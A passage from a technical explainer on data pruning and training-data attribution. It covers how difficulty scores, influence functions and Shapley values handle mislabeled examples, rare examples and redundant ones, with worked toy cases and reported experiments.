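Toneva et al. and Paul et al. noticed that a wrong label raises an example's score, but neither tested how this affects the usual way of pruning when the data is noisy. Freese and Theunissen (2026) ran this test in *Data Pruning*, using EL2N and forgetting events on an artificial dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed 30% of the training labels at random, removed the lowest-scoring examples in steps and retrained after each step. Accuracy collapsed with both scores. Most of the mislabeled examples were at the top of the ranking, so they were removed last.

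When Freese and Theunissen reversed the ranking to remove the highest-scoring examples first, accuracy initially rose and then stayed high. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as an ideal method that removes every mislabeled example before removing others at random.

They also pruned clean data much further than earlier researchers had. At moderate pruning levels, the two scores beat random pruning by only about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other datasets. When very little data remained, random pruning beat both scores, whichever end of the ranking was pruned first. This is probably because individually redundant examples can be essential as a group, like the three neighboring points in the toy dataset. Pruning by difficulty removes such examples together, while random pruning leaves some of each kind.

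*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, by Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, reports the size of the collapse. The researchers briefly trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with some labels changed, and scored every image. They then kept a quarter of the images and trained a larger network on them for as many updates as it would have made on the full dataset. In one test, they made a random 10% of the labels wrong. In another, they changed the labels of the 25% of images with the largest gradients, which were already hard.

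The table gives test accuracy for four ways of choosing which quarter of the images to keep. The last row is for keeping the easiest images, measured by how far the model's score for the recorded label exceeded its highest score for any other label over the course of training.

| Quarter of images kept | No added errors | 10% random errors | 25% errors on hard images | Wrong labels in the kept quarter, 25% case |
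|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 25% |
| Highest EL2N | 83.6% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 87% |
| Most forgotten | 87.4% | 82.2% | 72.4% | 30% |
| Largest margin (easiest) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.1% |

With 10% random label errors, keeping the top quarter by EL2N gives 27.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter. The wrong labels alone don't explain the whole drop. Even if all of them ended up in the kept quarter, they would make up 40% of it, and a random quarter with 40% wrong labels still reached 65.3% in a related test. The difficulty of the correctly labeled images doesn't explain the drop by itself either, since the top quarter of the clean dataset gave 83.6%. The drop probably comes from the combination of many errors and few of the easy images that would normally counteract them.

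Forgetting events still worked here, unlike in Freese and Theunissen's experiments. On CIFAR-100 with 25% errors, only 3.7% of the labels in the most forgotten quarter were wrong, and that quarter beat a random one by about 10 points. Training length may explain the difference. Freese and Theunissen counted events over 200 epochs and ranked never-learned examples at the top, while the small networks here trained for 40 epochs. A briefly trained network may never fit a wrong label, so it has few chances to forget it. Whether the most forgotten examples include most of the errors may therefore depend on details, such as training length, that descriptions of the score often leave out.

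The collapse also occurs with real human mistakes. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people relabeled every image. Horváth and colleagues recorded their own predictions before training the larger networks. With majority-vote labels, 9% of which were wrong, training on the quarter of images with the highest EL2N scores gave 48.0% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a random quarter. A second set of labels used a wrong answer wherever at least one person had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. Accuracy was then 5.4% for the highest-scoring quarter and 62.3% for a random quarter. The 5.4% is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes because people repeatedly confuse the same classes, and the network learned their confusions.

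Weighting examples by score instead of discarding them can fail in the same way. When Horváth and colleagues sampled images in proportion to gradient length, the 25% of images with wrong labels made up 83% of the draws during training, and accuracy ended at chance. Apart from a small correction, mislabeled images' share of the draws equals their share of the data times the ratio of their average score to the overall average.

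### Why a better error detector keeps a dirtier subset

Horváth and colleagues prove that any score good enough at detecting errors must fail in this way. They measure detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same AUC used in the tests of self-influence. It is the probability that a random mislabeled example scores higher than a random correct one. AUROC is 1 if the score ranks every error above every correct example, 0.5 if the ranking is random, and 0 if it ranks every error below every correct example.

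Let a be the fraction of the data that the developer keeps, taking the highest scores first. If

AUROC ≥ 1 − a(1 − a)

then the share of wrong labels in the kept subset is at least as high as in a random subset. For a = 0.25, the threshold is 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.8125.

To see why, suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are mislabeled and a score keeps the 250 it ranks highest. A random subset of 250 would contain on average 25 mislabeled and 225 correct examples, leaving out 75 mislabeled ones. If the score's subset has the same make-up, each of the 225 correct examples inside it ranks above each of the 75 mislabeled ones outside, which puts 225 × 75 = 16,875 pairs in the wrong order. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one mislabeled and one correct example, so at least 18.75% are in the wrong order and the AUROC can be at most 0.8125.

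A cleaner subset contains more correct examples and excludes more mislabeled ones, so it puts even more pairs in the wrong order. A score with an AUROC above 0.8125 therefore cannot produce such a subset. The threshold does not depend on the noise level, because changing the number of errors changes the number of wrongly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs by the same factor.

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. With 10% noise, it ranks all 100 mislabeled examples at the top. The developer keeps the top 250, so 40% of the subset is mislabeled. With 25% noise, every example in the kept quarter would be mislabeled.

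The threshold is lowest, at 0.75, when a developer keeps half of the data, and rises to 0.91 when they keep 10% or 90%. A score with an AUROC below the threshold can still give a dirty subset, because AUROC measures the whole ranking and pruning depends only on which examples are above the cutoff. At a = 0.25, the theorem guarantees a subset no dirtier than a random one only if the AUROC is 0.1875 or less.

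Measured scores were well above the threshold. In the test with 25% wrong labels, the loss of one small network had an AUROC of 0.93, and 77% of the labels in the highest-loss quarter were wrong. Averaging the loss over three networks took more computation and measured difficulty more reliably, but it made the subset worse. The AUROC rose to 0.98 and the share of wrong labels to 87%.

The same theorem applies to self-influence. Most of the methods that Schioppa and colleagues tested on MNIST had an AUC of at least 95%. A developer who used scores from these methods to choose which examples to keep, and kept anywhere from about 6% to 94% of the data, would get a subset no cleaner than a random one.

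A developer normally doesn't know which labels are wrong and so cannot compute the AUROC directly. Horváth and colleagues estimate it by treating a label as wrong if every small network gives it a probability below one half. In the test with 25% errors, this flagged 23% of the images and found 80% of the errors. About 12% of the flagged images had correct labels. The estimate was good enough to show that the loss was unsafe for pruning, but it confuses hard examples with mislabeled ones, as the scores do.

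### Why keeping the easiest examples is no general cure

Freese and Theunissen's results seem to favor reversing the ranking, which works as long as most of the examples the developer removes are mislabeled. Once those are gone, the developer starts removing the hardest correctly labeled examples, including rare ones and those near the boundary between two classes. The easy examples, which are often redundant, are removed last.

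The last row of the table shows the drawback of keeping only the easiest examples. The easiest quarter of CIFAR-10 was almost free of errors, and it beat a random quarter by 5 points when 25% of the labels were wrong. But it was 7 points worse than a random quarter when no errors were added, and 5 points worse with the human labels, 9% of which were wrong.

Even when many labels were wrong, the cleanest subset did not give the highest accuracy. Horváth and colleagues also kept the quarter of the images that looked cleanest according to their loss, which is close to the exact reverse of keeping the hardest ones. Only 0.05% of the labels in that quarter were wrong, and training on it gave 77.4% accuracy. A rule based on rank disagreement, which avoids images that are consistently among the hardest or easiest, kept a subset with 3.6% wrong labels and reached 85.9%.

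On Food-101, keeping either the hardest or the easiest half of the images gave lower accuracy than keeping a random half. The dataset consists of photographs of dishes, and its labels are more often ambiguous than plainly wrong. Accuracy was 82.7% with the random half, 77.8% with the easiest half and 74.2% with the hardest half.

Reversing the ranking also relies on errors being hard to fit, and this is most reliably true of random errors. Freese and Theunissen compared each example's rank before and after they changed its label. Examples that were hard to begin with tended to have a lower score once their label was wrong. This makes sense for EL2N, because if a network never predicted the true class confidently, its prediction differs less from the wrong label. Real mistakes are often on such examples, so a reversed ranking would remove them later than random errors. Freese and Theunissen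 warn that artificial errors may make the results look too good.

### The best order depends on the amount of data

Even if every label is correct, keeping the hardest examples is not always best. Sorscher and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which one linear classifier, the teacher, labels random points, and another, the student, learns from them. The closer a point is to the teacher's boundary between the classes, the harder it is. The student learns best from hard points when there are many points per parameter, and from easy points when there are few.

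Easy points show roughly where the boundary is, and hard points show its exact position. A student with little data overfits if it trains only on hard points, because it has not yet found the rough position. A student with plenty of data learns the rough position from whatever it keeps, so more easy points add almost nothing. When Sorscher and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N, they also found that keeping easy points worked better when they started with less data, and keeping hard points worked better when they started with more. Earlier researchers probably missed this switch because they started from large datasets.

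In the theory, the teacher's label is correct by definition, so a hard point is always a correctly labeled point near the boundary. In real data, the hardest examples also include mislabeled ones. Web data is abundant but noisy, so having plenty of data is not by itself a reason to keep the hardest examples.

The theory does cover a different kind of ranking error. A developer usually ranks the points with a preliminary classifier, whose boundary may be at an angle to the teacher's. The points closest to that boundary are then not the most informative ones. For large datasets, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further benefit if the angle is 10 degrees, and this limit rises to 46% at 20 degrees.

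If the ranking is accurate enough and the developer prunes larger datasets more heavily, the theory predicts that error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept. Without pruning, error falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of examples. Sorscher and colleagues found signs of the faster decline in experiments on several image datasets. However, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which rank examples by a score are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, and therefore cannot beat the power law.

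Most of the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tested did poorly on ImageNet, and even the best let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Pruning with any of the scores also widened the differences in class size, which lowered accuracy until the researchers corrected for it. A developer who prunes by difficulty can therefore lose much of a small class even when the labels are right.

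### Early tests on language data

In *BERT on a Data Diet*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022) computed GraNd and EL2N while fine-tuning BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. One task was to sort news stories by topic. The other, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The highest-scoring news stories had EL2N scores of 1.41, almost the maximum, and were plainly mislabeled. One, about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a college football practice, was labeled "business". Another, about gunmen kidnapping a CNN producer in Gaza, was labeled "sports". One of the highest-scoring pairs in MNLI was labeled as if the second sentence followed from the first, although the first called someone very fortunate and the second called the same person very unfortunate.

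Removing a few of the highest-scoring examples helped, as it had with images. When Fayyaz and colleagues kept the hardest 70% of MNLI and then dropped the top 4% of the dataset, the model did better than one trained on all the data. On the news stories, similar pruning only matched the full dataset. When they kept less than about 60% of MNLI, a random subset worked better than the hardest examples. The scores were also unreliable until the model had trained for a full epoch, partly because the highest-ranked examples before then were spread very unevenly across classes.

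Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, tested five scores, including EL2N and forgetting events, on SNLI, a dataset with the same task as MNLI. Most did not beat random pruning unless the researchers tuned them carefully. EL2N worked best when computed early in fine-tuning, and then only if they removed no more than about 25% of the data. Forgetting events did consistently better than random pruning, but the model learned so quickly that the researchers had to check every example once every 50 training steps to see any forgetting.

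They then added wrong labels to between 5% and 30% of the examples and tried three of the scores again. One was the self-influence version of TracIn, a close relative of GraNd. Removing the 5 to 10% of examples with the highest TracIn scores raised accuracy slightly, but apparently not by removing errors. At 30% noise, the overlap between these examples and the mislabeled ones (the number in both groups divided by the number in either) was about 0.11, no better than they reported for a random selection.

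## Influence on held-out examples: how a score gets a sign

Self-influence and difficulty scores are unsigned. An influence function has a sign because it estimates, without retraining, how much the validation loss would rise or fall if one training example had slightly more weight. The sign can distinguish a rare example from a mislabeled one, provided the validation set contains relevant, correctly labeled examples.

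### Deriving the score

Koh and Liang derive the formula for a model whose parameters θ minimize the average training loss R. We write g_i for the gradient of the loss on training example i.

1. Give example i a small extra weight ε. Training now minimizes R plus ε times the loss on example i, and the minimum moves from θ to θ + Δ.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the gradient of R at θ + Δ and ε times the example's gradient there must add up to zero.
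3. The gradient of R is zero at θ and about HΔ at θ + Δ, where H is the Hessian from the self-influence formula. To a first approximation, HΔ + εg_i = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g_i.
4. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the validation loss by about g_valᵀΔ, where g_val is the gradient of the validation loss.

Dividing by ε gives the rate at which the validation loss changes:

influence of i = −g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

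Removing an example from a dataset of n is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss after removal is g_valᵀH⁻¹g_i ÷ n. If the validation example is the training example itself, this is the self-influence formula, whose value cannot be negative. With any other validation example, the predicted change can have either sign.

In Koh and Liang's form, a positive influence means the example is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the validation loss. Most other signed scores, including the leave-one-out value, are positive for helpful examples. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, also reverse Koh and Liang's sign and note that the choice is arbitrary. A developer who misreads the convention when removing harmful examples will delete the most helpful ones instead.

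The Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the other training examples rises when the parameters change, and leaving it out can give a score the wrong sign. When Koh and Liang left it out in a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

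Neural networks rarely satisfy the derivation's assumptions. Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and H may then have no usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes the usual fix, which is to replace H with an approximation that never has negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal.

### A worked case

In two-class logistic regression with H set to the identity matrix, influence is −g_val · g_i. If the model assigns probability q to class 1 at input x, the gradient is (q − y)x, where y is the recorded label, 0 or 1.

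Both training examples below have the recorded label 1, and q is 0.1 at both inputs. Their gradients have the same length, 0.9, so an unsigned score is the same for both. The validation set has one correctly labeled example at each input.

| Training example | Its gradient | Validation example at the same input | Its gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, x = (0, 1), label 1 is correct | (0, −0.9) | Label 1 | (0, −0.9) | −0.81 |
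| Mislabeled, x = (1, 0), true label 0 | (−0.9, 0) | Label 0 | (0.1, 0) | +0.09 |

The two inputs are perpendicular, so neither training example affects the other's validation example. More weight on the rare example lowers the validation loss at a rate of 0.81, and more weight on the mislabeled one raises it at a rate of 0.09, so the sign of the influence score distinguishes the two examples.

The harmful signal is nine times weaker because the model already gives the second validation example's correct label a probability of 0.9, so its gradient is small. This imbalance is partly inherent, because the influence between a mislabeled example and a correctly labeled validation copy is q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25. The influence between a rare correct example and its copy is −(1 − q)², which can approach −1.

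The Hessian can widen the gap. If the curvature in the rare example's direction is 0.25 instead of 1, its influence becomes −3.24. The influence of a wrong label in an equally sparse direction would also grow fourfold in magnitude.

Both influences shrink toward zero as the model fits its training labels. At q = 0.99, with H unchanged, the mislabeled example has an influence of +0.0099 and the rare one has an influence of −0.0001. In logistic regression, H also shrinks as the model becomes confident, which partly offsets the decline.

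Jørgensen and colleagues avoid weak validation gradients by averaging influence only over misclassified test images. At the threshold where they caught nearly 90% of their mislabeled digits, they flagged only 0.40% of the correctly labeled ones.

### Harmful examples with correct labels

A harmful sign shows that a training example conflicts with the validation target, and even a correctly labeled example can do that. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a test image of a 4, from the unaltered digits, that the network classified as a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images had harmful scores, and all six were 2s that resembled the test image. On chest X-rays, only three of the ten images most harmful to one misclassified scan had flipped labels. Some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artifacts.

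Koh and Liang constructed a clearer case from hospital records. They trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would soon be readmitted. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who were not readmitted, so three of the remaining four were. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

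For one of those test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The one who had not been readmitted had a strongly helpful score, and the other three had strongly harmful ones. All four records were genuine, and the problem was the 20 missing records. A developer who deleted the three "harmful" records would have made the data even less complete.

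### Gaps and errors in the validation set

The toy dataset from the first section shows how a flawed validation set can make scores confuse useful examples with mistakes again. The table gives leave-one-out values, which are positive for helpful points, under three validation sets. The first is the original set. The second lacks the test point at −20.1. In the third, the test point at 0.34 has the same wrong label as the training point next to it.

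| Training point | Original set | No test point at −20.1 | Wrong label at 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each redundant point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 (rare) | +1/6 | 0 | +1/6 |
| 0.35 (mislabeled) | −1/6 | −1/5 | +1/6 |

If the test set lacks the point at −20.1, removing the rare training point changes no test prediction, so the rare point scores the same as a redundant one. If instead the test point at 0.34 has the wrong label, the classifier appears to get all six test points right. Removing the mislabeled training point then lowers the measured accuracy, so that point scores the same as the rare point.

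Influence functions fail in the same ways. In the logistic regression case, dropping the validation example at (0, 1) changes the rare example's influence from −0.81 to 0. Changing the label of the validation example at (1, 0) to 1 gives the mislabeled example an influence of −0.81, the same as the rare example had. A validation set drawn at random from the same data is likely to have both flaws, because it misses the same small groups and inherits the same systematic mistakes.

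In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of validation set matters for reward models. A reward model learns from human choices between pairs of answers, and developers use it to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers took 15,000 such choices and flipped 6.56% of them to favor the longer answer. Their validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. Influence detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 using this set, compared with 0.62 using validation pairs from a different dataset.

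They also applied the method to the original data, without planted errors, and asked people to check the 100 most harmful examples. The checkers judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random 100. Another 38 were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting all 100 would have removed many correctly labeled examples.

A targeted validation set also builds its own preference into the scores. When Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the 9.84% of examples with the most harmful scores, accuracy on the short-answer set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% from data with no planted errors. But on a matching set that favored long answers, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%, below the 41.8% from data with no planted errors. They flipped one and a half times as many labels as they had planted errors, so at least a third of the flips were on examples without a planted error. They suggest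 that some of these were existing mistakes. Others may have been correct preferences for an answer that happened to be long.

Even the choice of validation examples from a single source can change the result. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured, in standard deviations, how far influence scores separated differently labeled examples. The separation ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 depending on which 2,000 evaluation prompts the researchers sampled.

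### When the model has already fitted the errors

Clean validation labels don't guarantee that signed influence will identify mistakes either. Ye and colleagues tested it on the human labeling mistakes in CIFAR-10N and the 100-class CIFAR-100N. Once the network had fitted the noisy training labels, three standard estimators had AUCs of about 54 to 66%, where 50% is chance. Two of them did better on CIFAR-10N, at 63 to 81%, when the scores came from the best point during training.

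Ye and colleagues attribute such failures to the last step of the derivation, which treats the change in validation loss as linear in the parameter shift. Earlier work mostly blamed poor estimates of H⁻¹. But if the loss curves sharply around the trained model, the estimated change in loss can be far off even when the parameter shift is exactly right.

Their remedy is to tune the model on the clean validation set until it reaches a flat region of low loss, and then to use

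g_iᵀ H_val⁻¹ g_i

where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. This raised the AUC to about 96% on CIFAR-10N and 91% on CIFAR-100N. However, the new score is always positive. It has the same form as self-influence, with the validation set supplying the model and the curvature, so it measures how poorly an example fits the validation data. A rare correct example with no counterpart there would presumably fit poorly too. The method finds errors much better, but it gives up the sign that could have protected such an example.

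### Pruning preference data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested whether deleting examples with harmful scores improves a reward model. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, without the source texts, and crowd workers had marked the better summary in each pair. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model, scored every training pair against 100 validation pairs, removed some of the data and retrained.

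They compared influence functions with gradient similarity, which sets H to the identity as in the worked case above. Removing the most harmful 10% of examples according to influence functions raised accuracy by 1.5 points over training on the full dataset. With 1,000 test pairs, one standard error is also about 1.5 points, and the gain was not statistically significant. Removing the most harmful examples according to gradient similarity did about as well as removing random ones.

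The order reversed for helpful examples. When the researchers removed the 30% ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to chance using the gradient similarity ranking, but only to about 56% using the influence function ranking.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that helpful examples teach the model something new, in directions where the loss is still fairly flat and H makes little difference. Harmful examples would contradict patterns shared by most of the data, so they would lie in directions where the loss is steep. Gradient similarity can show that such an example points the wrong way, but it doesn't measure how surprising the conflict is.

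The study's own comparison of the two rankings fits poorly with the idea that H matters mainly for harmful examples. The methods agreed strongly about which examples were worst but hardly more than chance about which were best, and that idea predicts the opposite. The study also did not check whether the removed preferences were wrong, so it is evidence about accuracy after pruning, not about finding mislabeled examples.

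### Scores that change between training runs

A developer usually computes influence on one trained model, but the randomness of training affects signed scores too. In *f-INE*, researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of two images. One image had a high influence when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Influence functions and two other common methods also selected sets of examples that overlapped poorly across random seeds.

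Averaging over runs helps, but it hides how much an effect varies between runs, which can matter when choosing which example to remove. The same paper describes two hypothetical suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

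Averaging can also hide an example whose main effect is on the spread of outcomes. In a small regression problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. The paper therefore defines influence as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes. It also offers a reason influence functions work for neural networks. Under certain assumptions, they approximate the result of tracking the effect of a change in an example's weight through every step of a very long training run, even when the loss has many minima.

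The *f-INE* method also compares distributions. During a single run, it measures how well batch gradients align with the test gradient, both for batches that contain a given example and for batches that don't. It then tests how easily the two sets of measurements can be told apart. For a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, its scores varied 64% less between runs, relative to their size, than those of a method that uses only averages.

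Whether signed information appears useful can depend on the random seed and on which responses are sampled. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on responses it generates itself. The researchers trained three models that differed only in random seed. They had predicted that the direction of a response's gradient would identify the responsible responses better than the gradient's length alone, and better than chance. After they controlled for the responses' fluency, no seed clearly met both criteria. Length worked on the first seed, direction on the second and both on the third. When they generated new responses from the second model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance.

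### Early and late examples

Language models often see each training example only once, so an example's effect depends on what comes after it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate what would happen if one example were missing from the step where it appeared and everything else stayed the same. For an example at step s of a run with T steps,

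loss without it − loss with it ≈ η_s g_valᵀ (I − η_(T−1)H_(T−1)) ⋯ (I − η_(s+1)H_(s+1)) g_i

Here η is the learning rate, and each H is the curvature of the loss on the batch at that step. A positive result means the example helped. Every later step multiplies the effect by a factor. If the learning rate is 0.1 and later batches have a curvature of 1 in the example's direction, each step leaves 90% of the effect, so about 12% remains after 20 steps. If later batches have no curvature in that direction, the whole effect remains.

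A rare example therefore tends to keep its influence, while an example that resembles later ones tends to lose it. Wang and colleagues describe an early text about quantum computing that matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow. An early error should also matter less if later correct examples contradict it. An ordinary influence function uses only the final model, so it gives two copies of an example the same score no matter when they appeared in training.

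The researchers checked their estimate on a small network trained on handwritten digits for three epochs. They removed individual images and retrained the network with the same batch order. Their estimate correlated strongly with the real changes, while influence functions correlated very weakly. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for influence functions on a small network, but they tested only the 100 most influential images and continued training from the finished model instead of starting again.

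In a language model with 410 million parameters, the average influence of training examples was very high for a short period at the start, low for a long stretch, and then gradually higher toward the end. The first examples have more influence because gradients are large while the model is changing fast. Examples in the long stretch have smaller gradients, and many later steps dilute their effect. Wang and colleagues then chose training data by gradient similarity to a validation batch, only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. The model did nearly as well as one trained with this selection throughout, and selecting the data took less than a fifth of the computation.

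## Shapley values: what a low or negative value means

Leave-one-out values and influence functions measure what an example adds when all the others are present, so redundant examples score close to zero. The Shapley value, a signed score from cooperative game theory, also counts what an example adds when many of the others are missing. This gives redundant examples a positive value, but it can also give mistakes some credit.

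### Averaging over subsets

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the reward of a joint effort among the participants. Ghorbani and Zou apply it to training data, where the participants are examples and the reward is validation performance V. For example i in a dataset of n examples,

Shapley value of i = (1/n) × sum over all subsets S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] ÷ (number of such subsets of the same size as S)

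The formula averages the gain from adding example i over all subsets of each size, then averages those results across the sizes from 0 to n − 1. The result is the same as adding the examples one at a time and averaging the gain from i over all possible orders.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- An example that never changes performance gets zero.
- Two examples that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
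- If performance is a sum of parts, such as results on separate test points, an example's value is the sum of its values for the parts.
- The values of all the examples add up to the performance gained by training on the full dataset.

These properties make the division fair in a specific sense. None of them implies that low-valued examples have wrong labels, or that the highest-valued examples make the best training set.

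Suppose a group has m interchangeable examples, and accuracy rises by ρ as soon as any one of them is present. If m is at least 2, each example's leave-one-out value is zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) shows that each example has a Shapley value of ρ/m, because each has a 1/m chance of coming first in a random order.

### Estimating the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's performance on every subset of the training data, which means 256 subsets for eight examples and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by adding examples in random orders and retraining after each addition. Once performance is within the noise of the full dataset's, they stop and count the remaining gains in that order as zero. Even so, *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that such sampling could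 handle only about a thousand examples, and only for simple models.

They recommend a nearest-neighbor classifier as a stand-in for the real model, because Ruoxi Jia and colleagues had found an exact shortcut for it. Number the training examples from nearest (1) to farthest (n) from one validation example, and let c_i be 1 if example i has the validation example's label and 0 otherwise. If K neighbors vote and performance is the share of votes for the correct label, then

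value of n = c_n ÷ n

value of i = value of (i + 1) + (c_i − c_(i+1)) ÷ max(i, K)

Most of the computation is sorting the examples by distance, which is fast even for large datasets. For images, the distances usually come from the internal representation of a network already trained on other data. The values describe the stand-in classifier, which may depend on different examples than the real model does.

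The classifier for the toy dataset in the first section uses one neighbor, so the shortcut gives exact Shapley values. For the test point at 0.34, the four farthest training points have label 1, which is wrong for this test point, so they get 0. The points at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 each get 1/4, and the mislabeled point at 0.35 gets 1/4 − 1 = −3/4. The table shows each training point's average over all six test points.

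| Training point | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 (each) | 0 | +0.126 |
| 10, 10.1, 10.2 (each) | 0 | +0.098 |
| −20 (rare) | +0.167 | +0.188 |
| 0.35 (mislabeled) | −0.167 | −0.027 |

The redundant points now have clearly positive values. The mislabeled point still has the lowest value, but it is only just below zero. It loses 0.125 for the test point at 0.34 and gains 0.098 for the three test points of class 1, because in some subsets it is the nearest point with label 1. That gain equals the total value of each correct point near 10.

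### Evidence that mislabeled examples have low values

Ghorbani and Zou mislabeled 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 photographs of clothing. They trained a different kind of model on each dataset, then inspected the examples from the lowest Shapley value to the highest. The mislabeled examples had some of the lowest values, and finding them took fewer inspections than it did in leave-one-out or random order. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers but was close to random for the other two datasets.

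*Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on real errors. The researchers took 2,000 chest X-rays from a public collection whose labels came from software that searched the written reports. A tenth of the images were labelled "pneumonia". The researchers calculated Shapley values for a logistic regression model that detects pneumonia, then asked three radiologists to relabel 300 images and took the majority answer.

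| X-rays that the radiologists checked | Mislabeled |
|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest values | 65 |
| 100 with the highest values | 22 |
| 100 at random | 20 |

An inspector who starts with the lowest values would therefore find errors about three times as fast as one who picks at random. But a negative value alone is weak evidence that a label is wrong. In the training set, 830 images (41.5%) had negative values. If 20% of the labels are wrong, as in the random sample, there are only about 400 errors, so more than half of the images with negative values are correctly labeled.

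### Why small subsets detect errors better

Adding one example to a large subset changes performance very little, whether the example's label is right or wrong. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2022) prove that under certain conditions the variance of an example's average gain grows with the square of the subset size, while the gain usually shrinks. They also compared correct and mislabeled examples in datasets of 200. The average gains differed clearly in small subsets but were indistinguishable in subsets of more than about 150. The ordinary Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, including these large, uninformative ones.

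Kwon and Zou therefore drop the requirement that the values add up to total performance, since ranking examples doesn't depend on it. This leaves a family of scores called semivalues, which can weight subset sizes differently. Their version, Beta Shapley, has two settings, α and β. The score for example i is equivalent to its average gain when added to a random subset of the other examples, each included with probability t, where t is drawn with density proportional to t^(β−1)(1 − t)^(α−1). On average, t is β ÷ (α + β). Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value, and setting t to 1 gives leave-one-out.

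The scores were tested with logistic regression on 15 classification datasets with 10% of the labels flipped. The F1 score in the table is high only when most of the flagged examples are errors and most of the errors are flagged.

| Score | Average share of other examples present | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0.178 |
| Beta(1,16) | 94% | 0.228 |
| Beta(1,4) | 80% | 0.259 |
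| Ordinary Shapley | 50% | 0.411 |
| Beta(4,1) | 20% | 0.451 |
| Beta(16,1) | 6% | 0.458 |
| Gain with a single other example | one example | 0.442 |

Detection improves steadily as the subsets get smaller, until they are so small that training often fails. Beta(16,1) beat the ordinary Shapley value on 13 of the 15 datasets. Real errors were harder to find. On pairs of easily confused classes in CIFAR-100, Beta(16,1) had the best F1 score of the valuation methods, but it was only 0.225.

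A mistake can also look useful when it is added to a very small subset. In the toy dataset, the mislabeled point adds 0.5 to accuracy when it is the only training point, as any other point would. With one other point, it adds 0.07 on average, the same as the rare point. Its average gain becomes negative only when at least two other points are present. In a dataset of 200, Beta(16,1) includes about 12 other examples on average, which will usually cover both classes if the classes are similar in size.

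Kwon and Zou found that the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better on one task, deleting the lowest-valued examples from the full dataset to raise accuracy. They explain that the effect of deleting an example depends on what it adds when most of the others are present, so the large subsets matter for this task.

### Harm, redundancy and absence from the validation set

A low value can have at least three causes, and only one of them is harm. Even a harmful example may be correctly labeled. Ghorbani and Zou calculated values for 22 British health centers whose patient records were used to train a model to predict colon cancer. The center in Nottingham had a clearly negative value, and they suggest this was because its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor of diagnosis in the population as a whole, but the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ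 significantly.

Redundant examples get low Shapley values because they share the value of their group. If the group adds 0.3 to accuracy, each example gets 0.1 in a group of three but only 0.001 in a group of 300. Deleting all 300 would lower accuracy by 0.3, even though each one looks almost worthless.

The third cause is a validation set that doesn't test what the model learns from the example. Removing the test point at −20.1 lowers the rare toy point's value from 0.188 to 0.05, the lowest of any correct point. The mislabeled point's value rises to 0.118 without the test point at 0.34, which is the same value as each correct point near 10.

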